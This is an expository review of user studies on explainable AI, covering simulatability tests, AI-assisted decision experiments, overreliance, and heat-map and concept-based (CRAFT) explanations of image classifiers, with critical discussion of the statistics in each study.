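The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They came in person and passed a screening test. Some took part twice, with different data and a different method, so there were 39 tests, which produced 2,166 responses. One dataset contained excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The other contained census records, from which a network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

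Besides LIME, Anchors and the prototype model, the study included a "decision boundary" method, which finds a counterfactual explanation and shows the steps that lead to it. A composite method combined the other four.

### What the explanations contributed

The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins. Each response counts twice, once in the column for its type of data and once in the column for its type of simulation.

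| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | 11.25 ± 8.83 | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchors | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | 9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
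| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only LIME on income data and prototypes in counterfactual simulation produced statistically significant changes, out of 20 measured. The other changes were indistinguishable from zero, but this does not show that the explanations were useless. LIME's margin of error for film reviews, for example, runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. Some combinations of method and data had as few as three participants.

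The two positive results also need caution. LIME's true gain on income data could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points, and the gain from prototypes anywhere from 1 to 18. If none of the methods worked and the 20 comparisons were independent, two or more would still be significant about a quarter of the time. That estimate is rough because the comparisons overlap, but Hase and Bansal report no correction for the number of comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after a strict one.

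Whether prototypes appeared to help depended on the type of simulation. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people can see them beside the input. Participants could not look back at the examples during forward simulation, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. Rawshan and colleagues later found a similar difficulty with decision trees, so a small gain in forward simulation may be partly due to participants' limited memory.

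Individual items show other reasons for failure. The model rated a review positive when the review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", but negative when "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" replaced three of the words. Participants who had seen explanations predicted the change in only 7 of 13 responses. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", which no longer appeared, so the rule didn't apply to the new version. LIME gave every listed word a weight below 0.04, which suggested that no word mattered much. Both methods described the original output without showing what would reverse it.

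Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite method received the highest ratings for both kinds of data, yet the composite method raised accuracy by only 0.33 percentage points on income data. In counterfactual simulation, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for reviews and between −2.6 and 5.3 for income data. A modest relationship is possible, but designers have no reason from these results to rely on ratings to choose a useful explanation.

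### Letting people experiment on the model

Sixteen fixed examples may be too few to learn how a model behaves. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let participants edit the input and watch the output and explanation update. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People can tell the two apart only slightly better than chance, so participants could not predict the models well by judging the reviews for themselves.

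The study had 173 online participants. In each training round, a participant guessed the model's output, saw the answer with an explanation, and then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its original output. The edits could not change what the reviewer said about the stay. A test round without explanations followed every two training rounds, so that participants had less to remember. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average and so saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

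One model was linear, with a weight for each word. Participants who saw the weights correctly guessed its outputs 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who did not, which was not a significant difference. Even a transparent model can be hard to simulate when dozens of words contribute to each output. Similarly, the eight-feature apartment model was harder to predict than the two-feature one.

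The other model was BERT, a neural network for language that the researchers had adapted to this task. Some participants saw LIME explanations of it, and others saw explanations from integrated gradients, a feature attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral input to the actual text.

The researchers also trained a linear model to imitate BERT's outputs on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw the linear model's word weights as highlights, and another also saw the 20 words it associated most strongly with each class.

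| Explanation of BERT during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Average drop in confidence at test (points) | Outputs reversed at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Weights from the linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Weights and word lists from the imitation | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, but some helped people make edits that lowered BERT's confidence. Participants who had seen the word lists lowered it by 14.3 points more than those with no explanation, with a margin of error from 8.7 to 19.9. The weights of the model imitating BERT, shown alone, gave a smaller advantage that was not significant at the 5% level. Integrated gradients helped only while they were on screen, and LIME did not help at all.

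For the linear model, seeing the weights during training increased the drop in confidence at test from 5.9 points to 8.9. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but their table gives an interval for it of −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

LIME did poorly even though participants used its highlights. The first word they replaced was among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words 67.2% of the time. But editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation.

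Arora and colleagues argue that editing is a finer measure of understanding, because someone may know that a few words influence the model without knowing how all the words combine. Of the abilities described earlier, simulation tests prediction and editing tests intervention. The editing task also favours word lists, since about one edit in five used a listed word, and participants could still watch the confidence change during the test. The lists helped people manipulate BERT, but people who had them were no better at predicting it. Someone trying to fool a fake-review detector might care only about manipulating it, while someone deciding whether to trust it on a new review would need to be able to predict it.

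### What later studies kept

González and colleagues objected to hiding explanations during the test, arguing that people cannot learn a model's behaviour from so few examples and will rely on their own beliefs instead. They kept the explanations visible in their experiment, which had 123 online participants and used models that find the answer to a question in a passage. One model was usually right. Another had learned to pick the first place where the question's last word appeared, so knowing the true answer was little help in predicting the model's answer.

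For the accurate model, people predicted 84% of the answers with integrated gradients and 79% with a simpler gradient-based attribution method. A researcher who tested only this model would have recommended integrated gradients, but people predicted more of the odd model's answers with the simpler method (69%) than with integrated gradients (58%). Without explanations, they predicted only 16% of the odd model's answers and gave the true answer 48% of the time.

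Some of these large gains may come from people reading the answer off the highlighted words, which is the problem Hase and Bansal wanted to avoid. Hiding the explanations tests what people have learned rather than what they can work out from the display.

Later researchers adopted some of the controls but not others. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, again balanced the items so that the system was right on half. Fifty participants judged whether it had answered complex questions correctly. They were right 63.5% of the time when they also saw its answers to simpler sub-questions, and 58.2% when they saw only its main answer. The groups worked through different sets of questions in each condition, which avoided repeating items, but the explanations were visible during the test.

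Other studies have been less strict. In *InterroLang* (2023), participants could again see the explanations, and four of the six were the paper's authors. Researchers have also applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write about themselves, as in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Studies with people are hard to scale, so some researchers now use language models in place of the participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines this practice.

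## Explanations in AI-assisted decisions

In the tests of LIME, Anchors and prototypes, people predicted what a model would do. A loan officer instead has to decide whether Ruth will repay, and she can study the explanation, glance at it or ignore it. In a prediction test she would have to study it, because every question is about the model. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that results from such tests would not carry over to real decisions, so they tried nearly identical explanations in both settings.

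### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Participants looked at 24 photographs of food and considered whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered 18 of the 24 questions correctly, and its answers could come with either of two kinds of explanation. An inductive explanation showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar and left people to find the pattern. A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Participants who saw explanations had one kind for half of the photographs and the other kind for the rest.

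In the proxy task, 183 online participants saw the true fat content along with the explanation and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 participants answered the question themselves without knowing the true fat content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw the answer alone and 18 had no AI.

| Result | Similar plates (inductive) | Ingredient list (deductive) |
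|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The two kinds of explanation tied in the proxy task, and overall accuracy in the decision task did not differ significantly. But on the six questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw similar plates were right much more often than people who saw ingredient lists. Most people in the decision task still preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, so a designer who followed their preference would have chosen the explanation with which people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. People in the proxy task preferred the similar plates.

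Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. In the proxy task, participants rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the similar plates. People who only had to make a decision could avoid that effort by accepting the AI's answer, and may even have taken the harder explanation as a sign of competence. The researchers asked another 11 people to think aloud while deciding, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as participants in the proxy task had. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but they were also a small group, mostly graduate students.

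Explanations did appear to help overall. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone and 74% with explanations as well. But the statistical test for that last gain appears to treat 2,016 answers from only 84 people as separate observations, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Participants in the proxy task also knew the true fat content, so attention was not the only difference between that task and the decision task. Still, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

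### When people and the AI are about equally accurate

The AI in the food study was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did no better than they would have done by copying it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same problem in a series of earlier studies, including the apartment experiments. Explanations had improved people's decisions, but the AI would have done better alone. A stricter goal is complementary performance:

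team accuracy > the higher of (person's accuracy alone, AI's accuracy alone)

The team has the most room to do this when the person and the AI are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI did about as well as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

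The study recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each condition. Some worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence (its estimated probability of being right), and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted phrases for the reviews, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers, and short arguments for the logic questions, adapted from a test preparation book.

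Every kind of human-AI team was more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, but adding explanations never significantly improved on showing the AI's answer and confidence. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME highlights for the AI's chosen answer.

This average hides two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it for beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong. People had become more willing to accept its advice in both cases. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight. If highlights raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on the 42 and lowered it by 10 points on the eight, the average person would gain 0.84 correct answers and lose 0.8, for almost no net change. (These two changes are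 invented, because the paper shows the real ones only in a chart.)

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw its explanations were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly by themselves, so the researchers suggest that they noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. In the comments the researchers analysed, about 30% of participants judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering logic questions.

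Explanations also had little to add to the AI's confidence scores, because seven of its eight mistakes in each set of reviews were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Some participants used the scores by accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above a threshold, such as 85%.

These participants were online workers who learned after each answer whether they were right, which a doctor or loan officer rarely does. The null result still matches a broader pattern. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* quotes a meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes, in which neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. An average near zero can still include tasks where explanations help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study of deceptive text in which all three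 kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. Participants had more to gain there because they were poor at spotting deception unaided.

### How people's ratings of their own understanding change

People who accept wrong advice may believe they have checked it. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand things like bicycles and tides, and lower their estimates once they have to explain how these things work. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether feature attributions produce similar overconfidence.

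Their model predicted the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100. Participants saw 16 loan applications in a spreadsheet, with each entry shaded by its Shapley value. This is a feature attribution that averages the effect of an entry over the possible combinations of the other entries. The values satisfy

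predicted risk = average risk + sum of the Shapley values

The average risk was 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load more applications and try out invented ones.

Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 took part online. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effects of particular values and how those values interacted.

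| Stage at which people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges the predicted risk fell into, and in the other two, they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. They answered 2.85 questions correctly on average with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. They had learned something, but much less than their ratings suggested. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

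One likely cause is that people treat an effect they saw in a few cases as a general rule, which is the problem Anchors was meant to solve. In a random forest, the effect of one entry can depend on the others, and the shading does not show how.

The study gives weaker evidence that explanations cause the illusion. Online participants already rated themselves at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and everyone saw explanations before taking the test. In the classic experiments, trying to explain something reduces people's confidence, but in this study writing an explanation caused a significant drop only in the moderated group, who spent longer on it. Online, ratings fell only after people saw their scores, and a low score on a hard test would make most people less confident. Even so, a researcher who had collected ratings only after the explanations appeared would have recorded a significant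 gain in perceived understanding, without learning how little people could predict.

### Explanations that add no information

If an explanation can make people feel informed without teaching them much, an empty one might satisfy them too. Psychologists call empty explanations placebic. Shymanski et al. compared them with actionable explanations, which give people information they can use in later cases.

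Participants had to choose the age at which an American should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over a lifetime. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits. The actionable explanation was that this person would live a long time and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments. The researchers wrote both kinds themselves. Three groups of 63 people practised on ten cases, one group with placebic explanations, one with actionable explanations and one with none. They then solved ten new cases without help.

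The average error in the final comprehension test was 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was significant, but the difference between actionable explanations and none was not (p = 0.073). On a second measure, a cash bonus that shrank by a quarter for each year of error, the actionable group did significantly better than both other groups. The abstract therefore overstates how consistent the advantage over no explanation was. Placebic explanations gave no detectable benefit on either measure.

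People were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were placebic or actionable, with any difference under half a point on a seven-point scale. They also gave similar ratings for how much the explanations had helped them, but the results neither confirmed nor ruled out a difference. Satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly among these two groups and a third that received no explanations.

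People who rated themselves better prepared by the practice session tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.39), as did those who said the explanations had helped them (r = −0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). A questionnaire about preparation may therefore help researchers identify who has learned, even when it cannot show which explanation helped them learn.

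The test measured what people had learned about pensions, not their ability to predict what a machine learning model would do. The study's most useful feature for other research is its placebic group, because comparing an explanation with no explanation cannot separate the effect of useful information from the effect of having some text to read.

### What people already know about the task

Actionable explanations worked by giving people knowledge about the task, but most explanation methods provide only information about the model. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that information about the model can improve decisions only when people combine it with their own intuitions. They use "intuitions" to mean any relevant knowledge or beliefs about the task, correct or not.

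Their argument separates three things that a person might understand about an input x:

- the right answer, f(x)
- the model's answer, g(x)
- whether the model is wrong, which is whether f(x) ≠ g(x)

An explanation computed from g alone can help someone predict g, but to recognise a mistake, she also needs some information about f. If she can already see g(x), knows nothing about the task, and the model has no better answer to give, her best policy is to accept g(x). An explanation of g gives her no reason to do otherwise. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language. The alien could learn from highlighted words that a model associates "basketball" with the topic of sport, but it could not tell whether the association is right.

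In the food study, the AI gave a wrong answer about a plate of churros with chocolate sauce, and its explanation showed plates of sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Someone who recognises churros can see that the AI has mistaken the food. But fries and churros might both be above the fat threshold, so she also needs a rough idea of how fatty churros are. The alien could notice that the pictures differ, but it would not know whether the difference matters for fat. The explanation draws a person's attention to the mistake, and she uses her own knowledge of food to reach a better answer.

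Confidence scores flagged most of the AI's mistakes about reviews, but they aren't a counterexample, because Bansal and colleagues had adjusted them using reviews whose right answers they knew. The scores therefore contained information about f as well as g. Even so, if the AI is 60% confident in one of two answers, someone who knows nothing about the task should still accept that answer. A low score helps only a person who can read the review and judge it for herself.

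Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 online participants, who predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. A simulated AI gave its own prediction and highlighted the more important feature. For 106 participants, the labels "feature A" and "feature B" replaced "age" and "education", which removed most of their intuitions. This group agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who saw the real labels.

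Before the task, 70 of the people with real labels had said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with 90.7% of the AI's predictions when its explanation fitted these beliefs. They agreed with 83.6% when the AI made the same kind of prediction but its explanation highlighted age, in a direction they thought wrong. The explanation changed how willing people were to accept a prediction. But the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not directly confirm their theoretical results.

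Intuitions can also mislead. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, describes a study in which people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of task-relevant features. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate. Designers therefore need to find out what their intended users believe and whether those beliefs are reliable. Users' personal characteristics may matter too. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) found that, in a geography-guessing task, people's openness and experience affected which kind of explanation helped the human-AI team do better than either the person or the AI alone.

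### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people accept advice to save effort, a better explanation may not be enough, because they can ignore it too. Some researchers instead use cognitive forcing, which means designing the interface so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. In the simplest version, people make their own decision before they see the AI's.

Buçinca and colleagues cite experiments by Green and Chen that compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice. People were most accurate when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the advice. If the AI then disagreed with them, they had a reason to examine its explanation. A later study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), also concluded that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. This fits the third apartment experiment, in which showing people the model's weights did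 no detectable harm once they had set their own prices.

The gains have limits. Bansal and colleagues note that Green and Chen's teams were still less accurate than the AI alone. Buçinca and colleagues add that cognitive forcing does not work everywhere. Cognitive forcing also gives people no reason to look again when they and the AI make the same mistake. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI could present its doubts even when it agrees with the person, but they did not test this.

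Forcing also takes time. In the review tasks, 27% of people who said they had used the explanations for beer reviews, and 32% for book reviews, said the highlights helped them read faster. They would lose that benefit if they had to read the whole review and decide before seeing any highlights. A loan officer might accept the delay for a few difficult files but not for hundreds of routine ones. Interfaces could save some time by showing an explanation only when the person and the AI disagree.

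### Evidence for more than one answer

Another approach, known as evaluative AI, changes what the system offers. Instead of recommending an answer and defending it, the system presents evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the person. For Ruth's loan, it might list her missed payment and debt as reasons to refuse, and her four years in the same job as a reason to approve, without recommending either. (This evidence would have to come from data on who repays, since the bank's rule ignores years in the job.)

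Bansal and colleagues tested a similar idea, with one version of their interface highlighting the strongest evidence for each of the AI's two most likely answers. In a pilot with beer reviews, people who saw both sides were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who saw only the case for the AI's answer, but they were also less accurate when the AI was right. In the main study, the two versions did not differ significantly in overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

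The researchers then tried to get the benefits of both with an adaptive version. It explained only the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was above about 89%, and added evidence for the alternative when confidence was lower. People became less likely to agree with the AI on the uncertain items, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI is easier than finding the right answer. The adaptive version also gave no warning about mistakes that the AI made with high confidence.

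Two-sided explanations give people more to read, and participants were less likely to say that these explanations had helped them. For the logic questions, a researcher had to write a supporting argument for every wrong option, and a well-written one could persuade someone to choose that option. Removing the AI's recommendation could do more harm, since the AI's answer and confidence alone raised accuracy on those questions by 20.1% relative to people working without help.

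This was only a partial test of evaluative AI, because participants always saw which answer the AI recommended and how confident it was. A fuller test would compare the same evidence with and without the recommendation, and record decision time as well as accuracy.

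## From heat maps to concepts in image classification

When an explanation highlights a word in a review, the reader usually knows what the word means, but a heat map over a photograph marks only a region, and the reader has to work out what about that region affected the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could learn to predict image classifiers' outputs from such maps. The results were mixed, and some of the same researchers then built a method that uses concepts to explain how images are classified, and repeated the tests with it.

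### Predicting a classifier from heat maps

Colin and colleagues ran three tests, each with two classes of image. In the husky test, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues had asked people whether they trusted a similar network, not what it would do. In the leaf test, a network distinguished two plant families whose leaves cannot be told apart by shape, so participants had to notice details such as veins and edges. In the fox test, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

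Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. They did this three times, for a total of 15 training images and 21 test images. One group trained without explanations. Six groups trained with heat maps, and each group's maps came from a different method. A control group saw maps that a program had made without using the model, showing what stands out to the eye in each image. Nobody saw explanations of the test images.

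This design addressed several weaknesses that Colin and colleagues saw in Hase and Bansal's study. Each person took part in only one condition, so practice could not be mistaken for the effect of explanations. Participants never saw the true labels, and they could look back at the latest five training images during the test, so they had less to remember. The researchers collected responses from 1,150 online workers and analysed those from the 723 who passed a practice task, a quiz on the instructions and attention checks.

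Four of the six methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Saliency shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, integrated gradients adds it up along a path from an all-zero image to the picture, and SmoothGrad averages it over 80 noisy copies of the picture. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the picture on a coarse grid, so its maps show broad regions. Occlusion moves a patch across the picture and records how far the score falls at each position.

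The researchers measured the contribution of each method with a ratio they call Utility:

Utility-K = accuracy after K training images with explanations / accuracy after K training images without

They combined the three sessions into one score by taking the area under the curve of Utility-K. The published scores closely match the average accuracy with explanations divided by the average without, so a score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. In the husky test, people who trained with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5% and people without explanations averaged 61.6%, which gives Grad-CAM a Utility of 1.34.

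| Explanation during training | Husky test | Leaf test | Fox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation in the husky test, as were Saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients in the leaf test. No method helped in the fox test, where people without explanations averaged 59.9%, not far above guessing.

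Scores from different tests are hard to compare because Utility is a ratio. People without explanations averaged 75.2% in the leaf test, so the highest possible score, for perfect predictions, was 1.33, while in the husky test it was 1.62. Saliency's 1.13 in the leaf test is a gain of about 10 percentage points, but the same score in the husky test would be a gain of only 8.

Grad-CAM did best on huskies and Saliency did best on leaves. Colin and colleagues hypothesise that this is because the two networks relied on features of different sizes. Saliency breaks a large area such as snow into scattered dots, so a viewer may not realise that the whole background matters. Grad-CAM shows the background clearly but is too coarse to pick out a leaf vein. If they are right, a designer would need to know roughly what the network relies on before choosing a method to find out.

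### Why heat maps failed on foxes

To check whether the maps of foxes were wrong about the network, the researchers calculated each method's deletion score in each test, along with insertion and a third faithfulness metric called μFidelity. The fox maps were no less faithful than the others by these measures. In the two tests where heat maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful, and Colin and colleagues suggest that the relationship between faithfulness and Utility may even be slightly negative.

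Twelve scores, from six methods in two tests, are too few to establish a negative relationship. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, also found that researchers calculate faithfulness metrics inconsistently and that the metrics can be statistically unreliable, so rankings based on them may be untrustworthy. An unreliable metric would correlate poorly with Utility even if faithfulness mattered a great deal. The test results are a good reason not to choose a heat map by its deletion score, but they do not show that people learn equally well from false explanations. To test that, researchers would have to change an explanation's faithfulness and keep everything else the same.

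The complexity of the maps was another possible cause. The researchers estimated it from each map's file size after JPEG compression, since simpler images compress to smaller files. Simpler maps had higher Utility in the husky test, but the leaf test was inconclusive, and the fox maps were no more complex than the rest.

Colin and colleagues then proposed that heat maps show people where to look but not what to look for. A map might highlight a fox's ears, but the viewer can't tell whether the network responds to their length, their width or how pointed they are. This matters less when the highlighted regions of the two classes look obviously different, as snow and grass do.

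They tested the idea by cutting out the regions that each method marked as most important and measuring how similar the two classes looked there. The measure, LPIPS, uses a neural network to approximate human judgements of similarity. With Grad-CAM, the similarity was 0.24 for huskies and wolves, 0.31 for leaves and 0.38 for foxes. Across all methods and tests, greater similarity was associated with lower Utility.

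The researchers suggest that heat maps may stop helping once similarity passes a threshold, but their figures include an exception. Integrated gradients significantly helped people in the leaf test, even though its similarity score for leaves was 0.411, slightly above every method's score for foxes.

Similarly, an earlier experiment in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that heat maps helped people learn about some image features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

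Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), describes two responses to these tests. One was to train the networks to base their outputs on the parts of an image that people consider important. The other was to leave the networks unchanged and give people more information about what the networks detect, which led to CRAFT.

### How CRAFT finds concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) designed CRAFT to show both which parts of an image a network uses and what it detects there. With TCAV, an early concept method, people had to choose the concepts and collect example images of each. CRAFT is one of several later methods that instead search the network's activity for concepts.

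CRAFT begins with images that the network assigns to one class, such as "wolf", whether or not the network is right. The mistakes matter because users often need to understand a biased network's errors. CRAFT cuts the images into smaller crops and runs each crop through the first part of the network, which produces a list of numbers called activations. These are never negative in the networks CRAFT is designed for.

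CRAFT then looks for a small set of patterns that can be added together to approximate every list. Suppose the layer has only three numbers. One pattern is (2, 0, 1), which is strong in crops of snow, and another is (0, 3, 1), which is strong in crops of fur. A crop with activations of (3, 1.5, 2) is then 1.5 parts snow and 0.5 parts fur:

1.5 × (2, 0, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 3, 1) = (3, 1.5, 2)

For a real network, the software stacks the activations of all the crops into a table A and searches for two smaller tables, U and W, that minimise

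½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W

In this non-negative matrix factorisation, W holds the patterns, which are the concepts, and U holds the amount of each concept in each crop. The amounts cannot be negative, so a concept can only add to a crop's activations, and many amounts end up at zero. Each crop is therefore a mixture of a few concepts. The software displays the crops that contain the most of each concept but does not name it, so people decide whether the crops show snow.

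Some concepts are hard to interpret because the later layers of a network merge different features of a class. A single concept for "parachute" might combine several things that were still separate in an earlier layer. CRAFT can take the 10% of crops in which an unclear concept is strongest and factorise their activations at an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, and the user can repeat the process.

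A concept that people recognise may have little influence on the output. CRAFT measures influence by multiplying the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, running the altered activations through the rest of the network, and recording how much the class score varies. The total Sobol index of a concept is

average variance of the score when only that concept varies / variance of the score when all concepts vary

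For example, suppose the score is 3 × s + 1 × f, where s and f are the random multipliers for snow and fur. The variance due to a multiplier grows with the square of its weight, so snow accounts for nine times as much variance as fur. Their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. In a real network, the index also includes interactions, such as when snow affects the score only if there is fur in the picture.

To check these indices, Fel and colleagues removed or added concepts in order of importance and tracked the score, applying the deletion and insertion approach to concepts instead of pixels. Over more than 100,000 images, Sobol indices ranked the concepts better than TCAV's gradient-based measure. Functional metrics were reasonable here because the question was only about the network, and no group of participants could have judged so many images.

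Finally, CRAFT locates each concept in a full picture. An ordinary heat map traces the class score back to the pixels, whereas CRAFT traces the amount of each concept, so the user gets separate maps for snow and fur. The amounts are difficult to trace because they come from an optimisation, so the software uses implicit differentiation to calculate how the solution would change if the activations changed.

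In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts appeared to be dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. A heat map of the astronaut could not have suggested this explanation. But "ski trousers" is an interpretation of a group of image crops, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that concepts can be hard to define and that people may see what they expect in them.

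### Concepts in the same three tests

The researchers used the husky, leaf and fox tests to evaluate CRAFT with new participants. They also tested ACE, an earlier method that finds concepts automatically, and a version of CRAFT that showed the concepts for each class without locating them in individual pictures.

| Explanation during training | Husky test | Leaf test | Fox test |
|---|---|---|---|
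| Best heat map in each test | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT succeeded most clearly in the husky test, where people who used the full version correctly predicted 94.5% of the model's outputs. Those who saw only the concepts predicted 84.8%, little more than the 82.5% for Grad-CAM. Concepts and locations together helped more than either alone. For leaves, the full version beat the best heat map by only about one percentage point.

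In the fox test, people averaged 52.2% with the full version and 52.8% with concepts only, both below the 59.9% for people without explanations. These results fit poorly with the diagnosis that led to CRAFT. Colin and colleagues had attributed heat maps' failure on foxes to missing information about what the network detects. CRAFT was meant to supply that information, but it helped most with huskies, where heat maps already worked.

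CRAFT may have supplied the wrong kind of information. Crops of fox ears show what a concept looks like, but they do not show which property of the ears distinguishes the two species. The network's mistakes might follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 pictures, in which case no explanation would have helped. The test may also have been too coarse to detect a small benefit. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) makes this criticism of studies that use true-or-false or multiple-choice answers, because participants can guess them. Its participants instead divided their answer among several labels according to how likely each seemed.

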